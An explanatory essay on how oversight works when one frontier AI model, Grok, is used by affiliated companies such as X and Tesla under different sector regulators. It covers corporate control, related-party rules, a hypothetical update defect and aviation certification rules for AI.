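# Safety governance when one frontier AI model serves affiliated companies under different regulators

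## How one model comes to serve several affiliated companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and people can use it for many tasks its developer never specified. A company that has paid to train one has good reason to use it widely, in its own products, in customers' products, and in the products of other companies with the same controlling owner. This last use is called related-party deployment. One model may answer questions in a car, sort posts on a social network and summarize repair manuals for aircraft mechanics, while a road-safety agency, a media regulator and an aviation authority each oversee one of those uses. These authorities are sector regulators, each legally responsible for a single industry.

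The best-documented case is Grok, a family of models from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. As the model developer, xAI trains Grok and controls its weights and updates. The social network X and the carmaker Tesla act as deploying companies, building Grok into their own products. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, now owns xAI and X but not Tesla.

### The layers of a deployed model

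Grok in a car and Grok on X share a name, but each is built in layers, and different people can change each layer.

A model is built on its weights. In the prospectus for its 2026 share listing, SpaceX describes these as internal numerical values that training adjusts until the model can recognise patterns, and it expects future versions of Grok to have several trillion of them. Everyone who queries a given version uses the same weights, so a flaw in them is present wherever that version is used.

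Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones alongside them. A sister company's fine-tuned copy differs from the original but inherits most of its abilities and faults. When the original is updated, the copy stays the same until someone repeats the fine-tuning on the new version.

Above that comes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deploying company places before the user's input. The model processes them as text along with everything else, so they steer its output without guaranteeing it. Anyone with access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and leave the weights alone. (xAI traced the antisemitic posts that Grok made on X in July 2025 to faulty instructions, not to the weights.)

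Tools let the model do things such as check a calendar or order food. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working on. Permissions matter a great deal because tools can let a model cause harm directly, rather than only through people who believe what it says.

The product is everything other than the model: the screen or microphone, the filters, the logs, the rules on who may use it, and the person who may or may not check the output.

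Sister companies that use one model share its weights almost by definition. They may also share some fine-tuning, but their prompts, tools and products usually differ. This complicates oversight because sector rules mostly apply to products, while a fault common to several products can lie in the shared weights. A regulator that tests a car's voice assistant learns something about the weights, but only as they behave with that product's prompt and tools.

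There is decent evidence that Tesla and X use the same underlying Grok model. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reported in June that xAI had begun pushing one model, Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, to both Tesla's connected cars and X. But SpaceX's prospectus, from about the same time, called Grok 4 the current version, so an outsider cannot tell from the version names which weights are used to answer a driver on a given day.

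### Forms of affiliation

Affiliated companies are companies under common control, and that covers two arrangements that behave quite differently when something goes wrong.

A parent company's board can tell all its subsidiaries to stop using a model. SpaceX has been such a parent since 2 February 2026, when it bought xAI, which by then included X.

Tesla and SpaceX are separate companies, each with its own board and outside shareholders. The link between them is Musk, who is chief executive of both. He kept 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after its listing, according to Business Today (2026), and held about 20 per cent of Tesla's shares in November 2025. Statutes may well differ on whether that stake and his position as chief executive together give him control of Tesla. Either way, the consequence for safety is that neither board can order the other company to withdraw an update, and can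 only ask it to or invoke a contract.

A group can also buy from a developer that it doesn't control. The group's companies still share one model, but this is not related-party deployment. The outside developer owes them only what the contract promises, and it may serve many other customers with the same weights. However, a buyer can threaten to change supplier without coming into conflict with its own owner.

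### The Grok record

X was the first of these companies to use Grok, adding its chat function to the X app in 2023. X and xAI were still separate companies then, and merged in March 2025. SpaceX says X now uses Grok much more widely, to help users write posts and find content, to inform recommendations, and to help advertisers make their material. X also supplies data for the model, since its public posts are used to train Grok and give it current information.

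Tesla followed in July 2025. New cars shipped from 12 July came with Grok as standard, according to *テスラ車搭載のAI「Grok」が7月12日以降の出荷車に標準搭載* (天天值得买, 2026), a Japanese text that a Chinese car site reposted. To use it, a driver needed an AMD processor in the car, software version 2025.26 or later, a paid connectivity subscription and a live internet connection. The need for a live connection suggests that the model runs on servers rather than in the car. If so, xAI could replace the weights without Tesla sending the vehicle new software.

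Tesla has since expanded the assistant. It added navigation commands in its December 2025 update and began to bring Grok to European cars in early 2026. A demonstration of Grok handling climate control and phone calls circulated in August 2026 (AutoSpies, *BREAKING! WATCH! From Climate Control to Phone Calls*, 2026). In September, Tesla announced Connectors, which give the in-car assistant access to a driver's outside accounts (Bailey, *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*, 2026). *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (The News International, 2026) describes SuperGrok Heavy subscribers ordering coffee, managing calendars and preparing work documents by voice while they drive. These sources are mostly trade press repeating company announcements. They show that the features exist but contain little about how they fail.

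Tech Times states that Grok is an in-car assistant and that Tesla's driving system is separate software. The two are more closely connected than they were in 2025, though, because an assistant that can set a destination has some influence over where the car goes when the driving system is on.

Macrohard is a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla to build AI agents that operate computers the way office workers do. Musk said in March 2026 that Grok would do the planning and direct a Tesla-built agent that watches the screen and works the keyboard and mouse. But SpaceX told investors that the project was in its "very early stages" and that the companies had not finalised financial terms, intellectual property rights or how long they would collaborate, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. In December 2026 Musk demonstrated "Groktimus", which joins Tesla's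 vision technology to Grok so that it can control a computer in real time, by having it play a game. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, noted calls abroad for the technology to undergo verification. Groktimus closely resembles Macrohard, but it is unclear whether it is the same project under a new name.

The corporate structure kept moving through all this. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, in what Gioino (2026) called one of the biggest days in stock market history. In October Musk told investors that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a special committee of independent directors to discuss a merger, 

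according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*. A merger would have put Tesla, X and xAI under one board. It did not happen. On 7 December both companies disclosed that they had ended the talks without agreeing on a valuation, as ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026) reported, so Tesla remains a separate company that uses a model it does not control.

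Two supposed uses need more care, because people tend to assume them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. No public evidence shows that Grok runs in Neuralink's implant or in the software that decodes brain signals. In 2025 one trial participant, Bradford Smith, described a chat app, separate from the implant, that used Grok 3 to suggest replies and let him choose among them with the implant. SpaceX's list of its dealings above $120,000 with Musk's other businesses does not include Neuralink. This is weak evidence that Neuralink doesn't use Grok, since free or cheap access would fall below the threshold.

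The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses SpaceX's launches and reentries, generally one launch at a time. No public evidence places Grok in any of that work. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Grok handled some customer support for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but that is very different from running a flight computer. SpaceX is also the wrong company for studying aircraft certification, in which an authority approves a design and then oversees changes and repairs to it. Its closest link to certification is three aircraft that it keeps for its executives and staff, one of which a Musk affiliate maintains, and nothing connects Grok with them.

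| Company and use | Main regulators | What Grok does there | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | European Commission and Ofcom (online platforms); data protection authorities | Chat, help with posts, recommendations, advertising tools | Documented (SpaceX) |
| Tesla, cabin assistant | US road-safety agency NHTSA; European type-approval authorities | Conversation, navigation, errands through outside accounts | Documented (Tech Times, Bailey) |
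| Tesla, driving system | The same | Nothing known | Unsupported |
| Tesla and SpaceX, Macrohard | No sector regulator for office software | Agents that operate computers | Announced (Electrek) |
| SpaceX, Starlink | Federal Communications Commission | Some customer support | Documented, in press reports |
| SpaceX, launch and reentry | FAA | Nothing known | Unsupported |
| Neuralink | FDA | Nothing known in the implant; one participant's chat app | Unsupported as part of the device |

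The documented core is therefore smaller than the talk about Musk's companies suggests: a media platform, a car cabin and a help desk.

### Alphabet, and a group that buys from outside

Alphabet, Google's parent, seems to be the simpler case, with a model developer and several regulated businesses in one group. Google develops the Gemini models and owns YouTube. In May 2025, it said that a YouTube advertising tool uses Gemini to find the moments when viewers pay most attention.

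Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has taken Gemini closer to a safety function than Tesla is known to have taken Grok. In October 2024, its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path. They reported that it could handle only a few image frames at a time and could not use laser or radar sensors. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that its actual driving software includes a vision-language model trained using Gemini. That wording doesn't make clear how Gemini was used, which a regulator would want to know. If Waymo started from Gemini's weights, a flaw in them could have carried over, but much less would carry over if Gemini only helped to produce or label training examples.

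Alphabet's other obvious candidates are Wing, which flies delivery drones under FAA certification, and Verily, a health company that began inside Google and works in a field with many medical device rules. There is no well-documented case of Gemini being used in Wing's flight functions or in a regulated Verily device.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology and investment group, buys AI from an outside developer, OpenAI, in which it is also a large investor. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend $3 billion a year to deploy OpenAI's products across its companies. By that November its telecoms company reported that staff had made about 2.5 million custom GPTs for internal use. A custom GPT adds instructions, and sometimes files and tools, to OpenAI's model, so staff have made millions of variations on a model whose weights SoftBank does not control. India's Tata group, which owns an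 airline and a carmaker, announced its own OpenAI rollout in February 2026, starting with staff at its IT services company. Both are workplace deployments, and neither shows OpenAI's model inside a certified aircraft, car or medical device.

### An illustrative group and its defect

This example uses a hypothetical group because no real one has yet been documented using one frontier model in all four of the industries that matter most here. One parent controls a model developer and four sister companies. The developer runs a single set of weights on its servers, and each sister company adds its own system prompt, tools and product.

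- The aircraft maintenance company uses the model to condense manufacturers' manuals into task cards for mechanics.
- The carmaker uses it as a voice assistant that answers questions from the owner's manual.
- The device maker sells a home infusion pump, and the model turns a nurse's instructions into plain guidance on the pump's screen.
- The media platform has it apply a long moderation policy to users' posts.

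One night the developer installs an update that improves the model on nearly every test but sometimes makes it drop the word "not" from long instructions. "Do not release the aircraft until a second mechanic has checked the bolts" loses its "not". The pump gives a patient the instruction to restart after a blockage alarm, when the nurse wrote the opposite. On the platform, a rule against removing posts that report a threat becomes a rule for removing them. The output still reads well, so people are less likely to notice the fault than if the sentences were garbled.

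Suppose the fault strikes one long instruction in 10,000, independently each time. A company that tests the update on 1,000 such instructions has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no errors (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). If all four companies run tests of that size, the chance that none of them catches the fault is still 67 per cent. Once the model is in use, the group produces 50,000 long instructions a day, about five of which will contain the error. But a maintenance company that produces only 500 a day will see one roughly every three weeks, and may reasonably attribute it to a clerk's mistake.

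The aviation authority can act against the maintenance company and may receive a report about one strange task card, but it has no reason to hear about the pump. The device regulator can order the pump maker, but not the carmaker, to correct its product. An authority for AI models may have powers over the developer but receive none of the four companies' incident reports. Every company has a regulator, but all of the regulators can miss the pattern even if each does its job properly.

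This is an oversight gap, meaning a risk for which no single authority has both the information and the legal power to act. An authority does not close the gap if it can see the common fault but can order a remedy in only one industry, or if it could order the developer to withdraw the update but never learns of the errors. If the carmaker's own system prompt caused the fault, the vehicle regulator could in principle find it and order a fix on its own, so there would be no oversight gap, however serious the harm.

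## How the group decides to adopt its own model

Somebody at the pump company had to decide to use the parent's model before the faulty update could reach the hypothetical group's infusion pumps. A company usually does a lot of safety work before buying from an unaffiliated supplier, because it will have to deal with any faults. When the seller is its parent, it has less reason to do that work and fewer people who can insist on it.

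### Buying from an independent developer

Suppose the pump maker buys a model from a developer it has no ties with. Its engineers first collect 2,000 real instructions from nurses, run them through three rival models and count the errors, separating clumsy phrasing from reversed meanings. The company then has a reason for its choice and knows which model to use as a fallback.

Its quality staff then send the developer a safety questionnaire. They ask what the model tends to get wrong, how often the weights change, who tests a new version, and whom to call if a pump displays nonsense outside working hours. They may also ask whether the people who built the model still work there. That question would have been awkward for xAI in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated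 pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about SpaceX's listing documents. SOC said they omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, and Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC was worried about the value of xAI's assets, but a pump maker would want the same facts to judge whether anyone left at the developer could explain a fault.

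The developer may answer carelessly or leave things out, so a careful buyer also negotiates audit rights. These let the buyer inspect test records and incident logs, or send in an outside specialist. Warranties turn the most important answers into promises the buyer can enforce. For example, the developer might warrant that no new version will reach the pump without 30 days' notice and that the old one will stay available during that period.

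Finally, the buyer needs a right to leave, as some of SpaceX's own customers have. US government agencies, which buy AI products and launches from SpaceX, can end their contracts at will and without notice, and can audit the costs, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its listing prospectus. A cost audit is very different from a safety audit, but a customer that can leave has some hope of getting both.

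Frontier developers tend to sell on standard terms, and a small manufacturer, such as a pump maker that spends $2 million a year, will rarely get them to rewrite a contract. The group should therefore judge an in-house model against an outside purchase that also has flaws.

### When buyer and seller share an owner

The comparison with rival models is probably the first step the group drops. If the parent has spent billions on training a model, the pump maker's engineers know it wants them to pick that one, and a test that ranks it third is awkward for everybody. Nothing public shows whether Tesla tested Grok against rivals before putting it in cars. A phone call between colleagues who trust each other can easily replace the questionnaire, and an auditor from one company may hesitate to write a harsh report on another company with the same boss.

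Warranties are also weaker within the group. If X won damages from xAI, the money would move from one part of SpaceX to another, and the parent would lose nothing. Tesla's outside shareholders could gain from a claim against xAI, but Tesla's managers would have to bring it against a company led by their own chief executive.

Leaving is also harder, partly because the companies pay each other for goods and services. Electrek (2026), CleanTechnica's *Tesla Got $573 Million from SpaceX and xAI in 2025* and Particle.news' *Tesla’s Amended Filing Shows $573 Million in Sales to xAI and SpaceX* reported the payments from SpaceX and xAI that Tesla disclosed in its amended annual report. SpaceX gave its own figures for many of the same dealings.

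| Payment in 2025 | SpaceX's figure | Tesla's figure |
|---|---|---|
| xAI to Tesla, mainly for batteries | $506 million | $430.1 million |
| SpaceX to Tesla, mainly for vehicles | $147 million | $143.3 million |
| Tesla to SpaceX, commercial, licensing and support agreements | Not listed | $11.4 million |
| Tesla to xAI | $2 million | $4 million |
| Tesla to X, advertising | $4 million | $3.3 million |
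| Tesla to SpaceX, use of aircraft | $2 million | $0.4 million |

The two sets of figures don't match, probably in large part because the companies record the same deal at different times. By Tesla's figures, it received $573.4 million, about 30 times the roughly $19 million it paid out. xAI bought another $303 million of goods and services from Tesla in the first four months of 2026. Tesla also owns almost 19 million SpaceX shares, which began as a $2 billion investment in xAI. If Tesla dropped Grok over a safety dispute, it would be quarrelling with a large battery customer in which it has invested.

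SpaceX reports xAI's income from Tesla as a single line covering commercial, licensing and support agreements, so the amount Tesla pays for Grok itself is unclear.

### What related-party rules test

Company law and stock exchange rules have long dealt with deals in which an insider stands on both sides, because the insider could profit at other shareholders' expense. The usual safeguards are disclosure, fair terms, and approval by directors without a conflict.

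At SpaceX, the policy covers any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of shares, and their close families. SpaceX committed to having its audit committee approve or reject these transactions. A committee member with an interest in a transaction may not join the discussion or vote. SpaceX expected the committee to start with two members, the venture capitalists Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Jurvetson sat on Tesla's board until 2020.

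Fair terms are usually those an unrelated company would have got. Tesla states in its amended annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K/A*) that its dealings with directors' other companies meet that standard. SpaceX makes a similar statement about its own agreements with Tesla, but not about xAI's agreements with Tesla, which it lists directly below. The omission may only be a drafting choice, but xAI's agreements are the ones that would cover Grok.

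Grok's most extensive use, on X, seems to fall outside the related-party policy. X and xAI both belong to SpaceX, so an arrangement between them is internal business unless a related person has a separate stake in it. X has no outside shareholders to protect, and related-party rules were never meant to protect its users.

Directors with no stake in a deal may still depend on someone who has one. Musk held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes before the offering and about 82.4 per cent after it, which Fortune (2026) noted was enough to elect or remove a majority of the board. SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations. SpaceX planned to use some of these exemptions, which don't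 extend to the audit committee. By its own count, five of its eight directors were independent anyway, though all five owe their seats to Musk's votes.

Ira Ehrenpreis sits on the boards of Tesla and SpaceX, and each board classes him as independent. He chairs Tesla's pay committee and was also due to chair SpaceX's, as *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) notes. Each board's finding may be reasonable when its company is considered alone, but in a negotiation over Grok he would owe loyalty to both the buyer and the seller, and Musk would be chief executive of both.

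### A fair price without a safety review

A deal can satisfy all these rules even if nobody has checked that the product is safe. Suppose the pump maker pays its sister company $2 million a year for the model, and outside developers quote between $1.8 million and $2.5 million. Directors with no conflict approve the deal, and the company discloses it. The shareholders have no grounds for complaint, even though nobody has tested the model on nurses' instructions.

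The $120,000 threshold is a poor guide to danger because it is based on the amount of money involved. The committee might never review a free trial of the same model on 5,000 pumps, but it would review a $130,000 order for office chairs from a director's brother. SpaceX expects its audit committee to weigh whatever facts it considers relevant, so members could ask for a safety assessment, but SpaceX's summary of the policy doesn't require one.

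A fair price is also weak evidence of why a company bought something. SpaceX bought 1,279 of Tesla's Cybertrucks in the last quarter of 2025, 18 per cent of all US Cybertruck registrations. CleanTechnica thought it more likely than not that SpaceX was helping Tesla with a slow seller. That is a guess, but it would be just as plausible if SpaceX had paid the full list price. A company might similarly adopt a sister company's AI model to help that company.

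Both companies took much more care over their merger talks in autumn 2026 than over adopting Grok. Three Tesla directors and two from SpaceX led the special committees, according to *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, a Chinese news item from 钛媒体, and Ehrenpreis was not among them. 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*, reported that Musk said he had recused himself, although SpaceX maintained that a deal would still need his approval. Musk had called the merger "a good idea", according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, but Robyn Denholm, who chaired Tesla's board and led its committee, told shareholders on 3 December that there was no agreement and might never be one. Both boards could evidently set up a separate review when shareholders' money was at stake, but neither company has announced a comparable committee to examine Grok before it went into cars.

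Some joint projects have no finished terms to review, including Macrohard, the office-agent project, and Terafab, a chip factory that Musk announced in March 2026. Two months later, SpaceX cited only a general framework with Tesla for Terafab and warned investors that neither Tesla nor Intel, a third partner, had to stay in the project, according to Electrek. When a company buys from an unaffiliated supplier, the two normally agree on terms before announcing the deal. Macrohard's basic terms were still open, so the companies had presumably not settled who must repair a faulty agent.

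### The dispute over concentrated control

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that Musk's power should worry investors even if he knows best how to make SpaceX valuable. Many investors believe he does, so they see his power as a benefit and want outsiders to interfere as little as possible. But Bebchuk and Kastiel say he may still take an unfair share of that value, because SpaceX's charter and its incorporation in Texas leave him free to arrange related-party deals in his own favour. He may also keep for himself business opportunities that come to SpaceX. They add that his control could outlast his abilities or pass to heirs whom the prospectus does not name. He could also sell most of his shares without losing control, and he has not promised SpaceX any particular amount of his time.

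Musk has a financial incentive to favour SpaceX in its deals with Tesla, because he owns a larger share of SpaceX. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reports that he owns about 22 per cent of Tesla. Before the listing he held between 42 and 50 per cent of SpaceX's shares, depending on whether one counts his options and unvested stock. At those proportions, a deal that moved one dollar of value from Tesla to SpaceX would leave him 20 to 28 cents better off.

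Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument is about money and applies only partly to safety. Someone who can influence what Tesla pays for Grok can also influence when it launches, and may be impatient. But if Grok caused a safety problem, he could also have it removed from every car and from X the same afternoon, while two unrelated companies would still be disputing who was responsible.

Affiliation has other advantages. A developer that would never show outsiders its weights or raw test results, for fear of leaks, may share them with a sister company's engineers. People who understand pumps can work directly with the people who trained the model, which can save weeks of negotiation over a fix. The parent also bears the cost of a pump recall, so it has a stronger reason than an outside developer to hold back a doubtful release.

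The sister companies could pool their tests, too. In the earlier example, four separate 1,000-instruction tests together had only a 33 per cent chance of catching the fault. If each company gave the developer 7,500 instructions to run before every release, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. An independent developer could offer its customers the same service, but they would have to trust it, and perhaps one another, with their data. There is little public evidence on whether Musk's companies use any of these advantages.

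### An engineer's lawsuit

Where formal checks are weak, more depends on employees who object. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok and left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's listing. He alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He says he feared that Grok would stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He also claims that trying to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

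In his complaint, Kim treats Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, in which it compared itself to Hitler, as proof that he was right. He says he afterwards worked on reassessing the model's political bias (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). He presents himself as a whistleblower and argues that xAI's alleged neglect of safety may have broken consumer protection, weapons and other laws.

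These are one party's allegations. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported that neither company had commented by 11 June, and it is unclear what has happened in the case since. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so he has both expertise and a public position to defend.

The lawsuit concerns what happened inside xAI, so even if every claim is true, it does not show whether anyone at Tesla heard the warnings. Tesla began shipping new cars with Grok as standard in the same month as the posts about Hitler. A company with no ties to xAI might well have waited. An outside customer with audit rights could have interviewed engineers like Kim. If Tesla had no such rights, its safety staff may have learned of the dispute from the press, nine months after Kim left.

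### Restoring the missing checks

A group could write most of the missing steps into the contract between its companies. The useful terms would be specific:

- The deploying company tests the model against at least one outside rival before adopting it and at each major new version, and keeps the results.
- An auditor from outside the group can read the developer's test records and talk to its engineers in private.
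- The developer gives notice of every update, and the deploying company's head of safety can stay on the old version without asking the shared owner.
- The developer tells every company in the group about a serious fault that any one of them reports.
- If the developer breaks these terms, the deploying company switches the feature off until an outside reviewer clears it.

The last term replaces damages, which do little when both companies belong to one parent. It works only if the product can run without the model, so the pump maker would need a fallback ready, even if that is just the nurse's original text.

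The reviewer needs protection from the shared executive. Tesla's audit committee could hire a reviewer now. Its members in April 2026 were Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch, none of whom sat on SpaceX's board. They could have the reviewer report only to them and require their consent before anyone dismisses the reviewer. X has no equivalent, because the independent directors above it sit on the board of the company that also owns xAI.

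Few outsiders could force a group to accept such terms. The SEC and Nasdaq could ask for fuller disclosure, but their job is to protect investors. Large customers can bargain for themselves, as the US government does. Sector regulators are better placed, because they could refuse to treat common ownership as a substitute for checking a supplier. In the preamble to its 1996 quality rule for device makers, the FDA explained that they must apply purchasing controls even to products from a sister facility or other corporate affiliate. It replaced the rule in February 2026 with one based on ISO 13485, an international standard that also requires manufacturers to evaluate their suppliers.

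Shareholders could also press for a review. They would have a much better chance at Tesla, where investors other than Musk hold more than three-quarters of the company. At SpaceX his votes would decide the matter, so if he opposed an outside review of how X uses Grok, only a regulator or a court could impose one.

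## What the aviation, car, medical device and media regulators each examine

A regulator can require a review only of products its rules cover. In aviation, cars and medicine, coverage depends mostly on intended use, meaning the job the maker says the product should do. The same model weights could therefore run in an FDA-cleared medical device, a car feature that no authority has approved and a help desk that no safety regulator oversees. For online platforms, by contrast, European and British law covers the whole service, whatever its parts are for.

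### Aircraft

Nobody may sell an airliner, or fit a new instrument to an existing one, until the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU has approved the design. The applicant must show that each system performs its intended function and that no failure creates an unacceptable hazard. These requirements also apply to AI. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate needs a new certification before it can carry AI.

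How closely the system is examined depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers work out the worst plausible result of a failure and give the system a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the software must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software that both agencies accept.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
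|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that every requirement has a test. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself, and someone independent must check much of the work.

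The standard concentrates on how people write and check software, because testing alone can't show that a failure is rare enough. By convention, a catastrophic failure on a large airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence, an applicant would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

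Neural networks fit this method badly. Under DO-178C a developer traces every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and nobody can do that with trained weights. The usual measure of how thorough tests are, the share of the code they run, also stops working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network uses all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the problem from the applicant's side. The FAA's example of a large network has "thousands of weights", whereas the Grok version that xAI began sending to Tesla's cars in June 2026 has 1.5 trillion.

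The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects, starting with ones that can do little damage. Collins, which makes avionics, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. A bad recommendation wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it would work in and its training data, and gave the FAA test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded it in an issue paper, a document that settles such questions for one project. Although the network was only a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its demands.

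In its roadmap, the FAA planned to turn this experience into general policy, with papers on particular uses due in early 2026. It thought methods for the most critical functions might be possible in three to five years, but only for "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service. Systems that keep learning in flight are a lower priority. Progress has been slow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US National Transportation Library on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

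EASA began with general guidance and has applied it to early projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's AI programme manager as ruling out machine learning at levels A and B for now. Training must also use labelled examples and finish before the system enters service.

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover the evidence an applicant would need about data, performance, explanations and human oversight, and EASA expects them to maintain today's level of safety. The proposal is the first step, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second was due in 2026 to write the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 to other countries' authorities as a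 proposal.

Two related documents are also unfinished. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a new issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning that could do for AI what DO-178C does for ordinary software, was due in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group drafting the standard, now gives a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D.

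A frontier model would have trouble with both agencies. EASA's guidance calls for a record of the whole path from raw data to finished model, and for evidence that the data suit the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. A developer that trains on public social media posts, as xAI does, could hardly provide that. The FAA is more interested in the finished model, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it finds ED-324 too focused on the development process. This may still not help a company that can't see its supplier's training records, because the FAA also wants data that cover the full range of valid inputs, and nobody can define everything a pilot might ask a chatbot. A narrow model derived from a frontier model would have a better chance, particularly if its weights stayed fixed and it had only a few possible outputs.

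The FAA oversees a model developer mainly through the applicant. Its roadmap makes the AI developer responsible for showing that the system is acceptable, and a manufacturer with a production certificate must let the FAA witness tests at its suppliers. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the FAA can withhold approval. That threat is powerful against an aircraft maker but much weaker against a developer with a billion other users, and it gives the FAA no say over the model's use in cars or on social media.

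Britain left EASA's system at the end of 2020. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) now certifies designs under rules largely inherited from the EU, so EASA's specifications will not apply there unless Britain adopts them.

### Repair shops, rockets and offices

The illustrative group's maintenance company uses its model to write task cards for mechanics. The model isn't installed in an aircraft, so nobody has to certify it as part of the aircraft's design.

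Aviation authorities oversee the company, but neither EU nor US rules require them to approve the program that writes its work cards. EU rules require an approved repair organisation to copy the manufacturer's maintenance data accurately onto its cards or refer the mechanic to the exact task in the manual. US rules require mechanics to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method that the FAA accepts. A card that omits the word "not" from an instruction breaks both sets of rules. But inspectors mostly review the company's procedures and sample its records, and one who looks at 50 cards has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing a fault that affects one card in 10,000.

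EASA has proposed, for discussion, that such tools may not need approval of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Under this proposal, if people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should go through qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for the job.

Much then depends on what the company means by verification. At three minutes a card, checking 500 cards a day against the manuals takes 25 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. That could wipe out most of the savings that made the model attractive, so the company has a reason to let checkers skim. The company could also leave the checking to the mechanic who uses the card, but that mechanic isn't really independent and may not have the manual open.

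EASA reported that, at one of its annual AI events, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists troubleshooting support among its examples of AI in aircraft maintenance. Neither source shows a frontier model in routine use on a certified fleet.

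SpaceX's rockets need a launch licence from the FAA, not a design certificate. Since March 2026, a single rule, Part 450, has governed all the agency's launch and reentry licensing (FAA, 2026).

Under Part 450, an operator must identify any software or data that could endanger the public through its "intended operation, unintended operation, or non-operation" (*§ 450.141*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile). The operator then grades each item by its degree of control over the hazard and the hazard's severity. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains how to set safety requirements for each grade. The rule covers more than intended function. If an office assistant prepared a data file that ended up in a rocket's flight-safety system, the rule would cover that file even if the assistant's developer never anticipated that use.

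Part 450 also gives the FAA unusually direct access to suppliers. A licensee must let FAA officials observe contractors' and subcontractors' activities connected with a licensed launch, according to eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. If Grok took on a safety-critical role in a launch, the FAA could observe the relevant work at xAI, and SpaceX would have to apply for a licence modification before changing that role. The rule protects the public and their property, so a fault that could only ruin a customer's satellite would not trigger the same scrutiny. In Europe, national governments license launches, and in Britain the CAA does.

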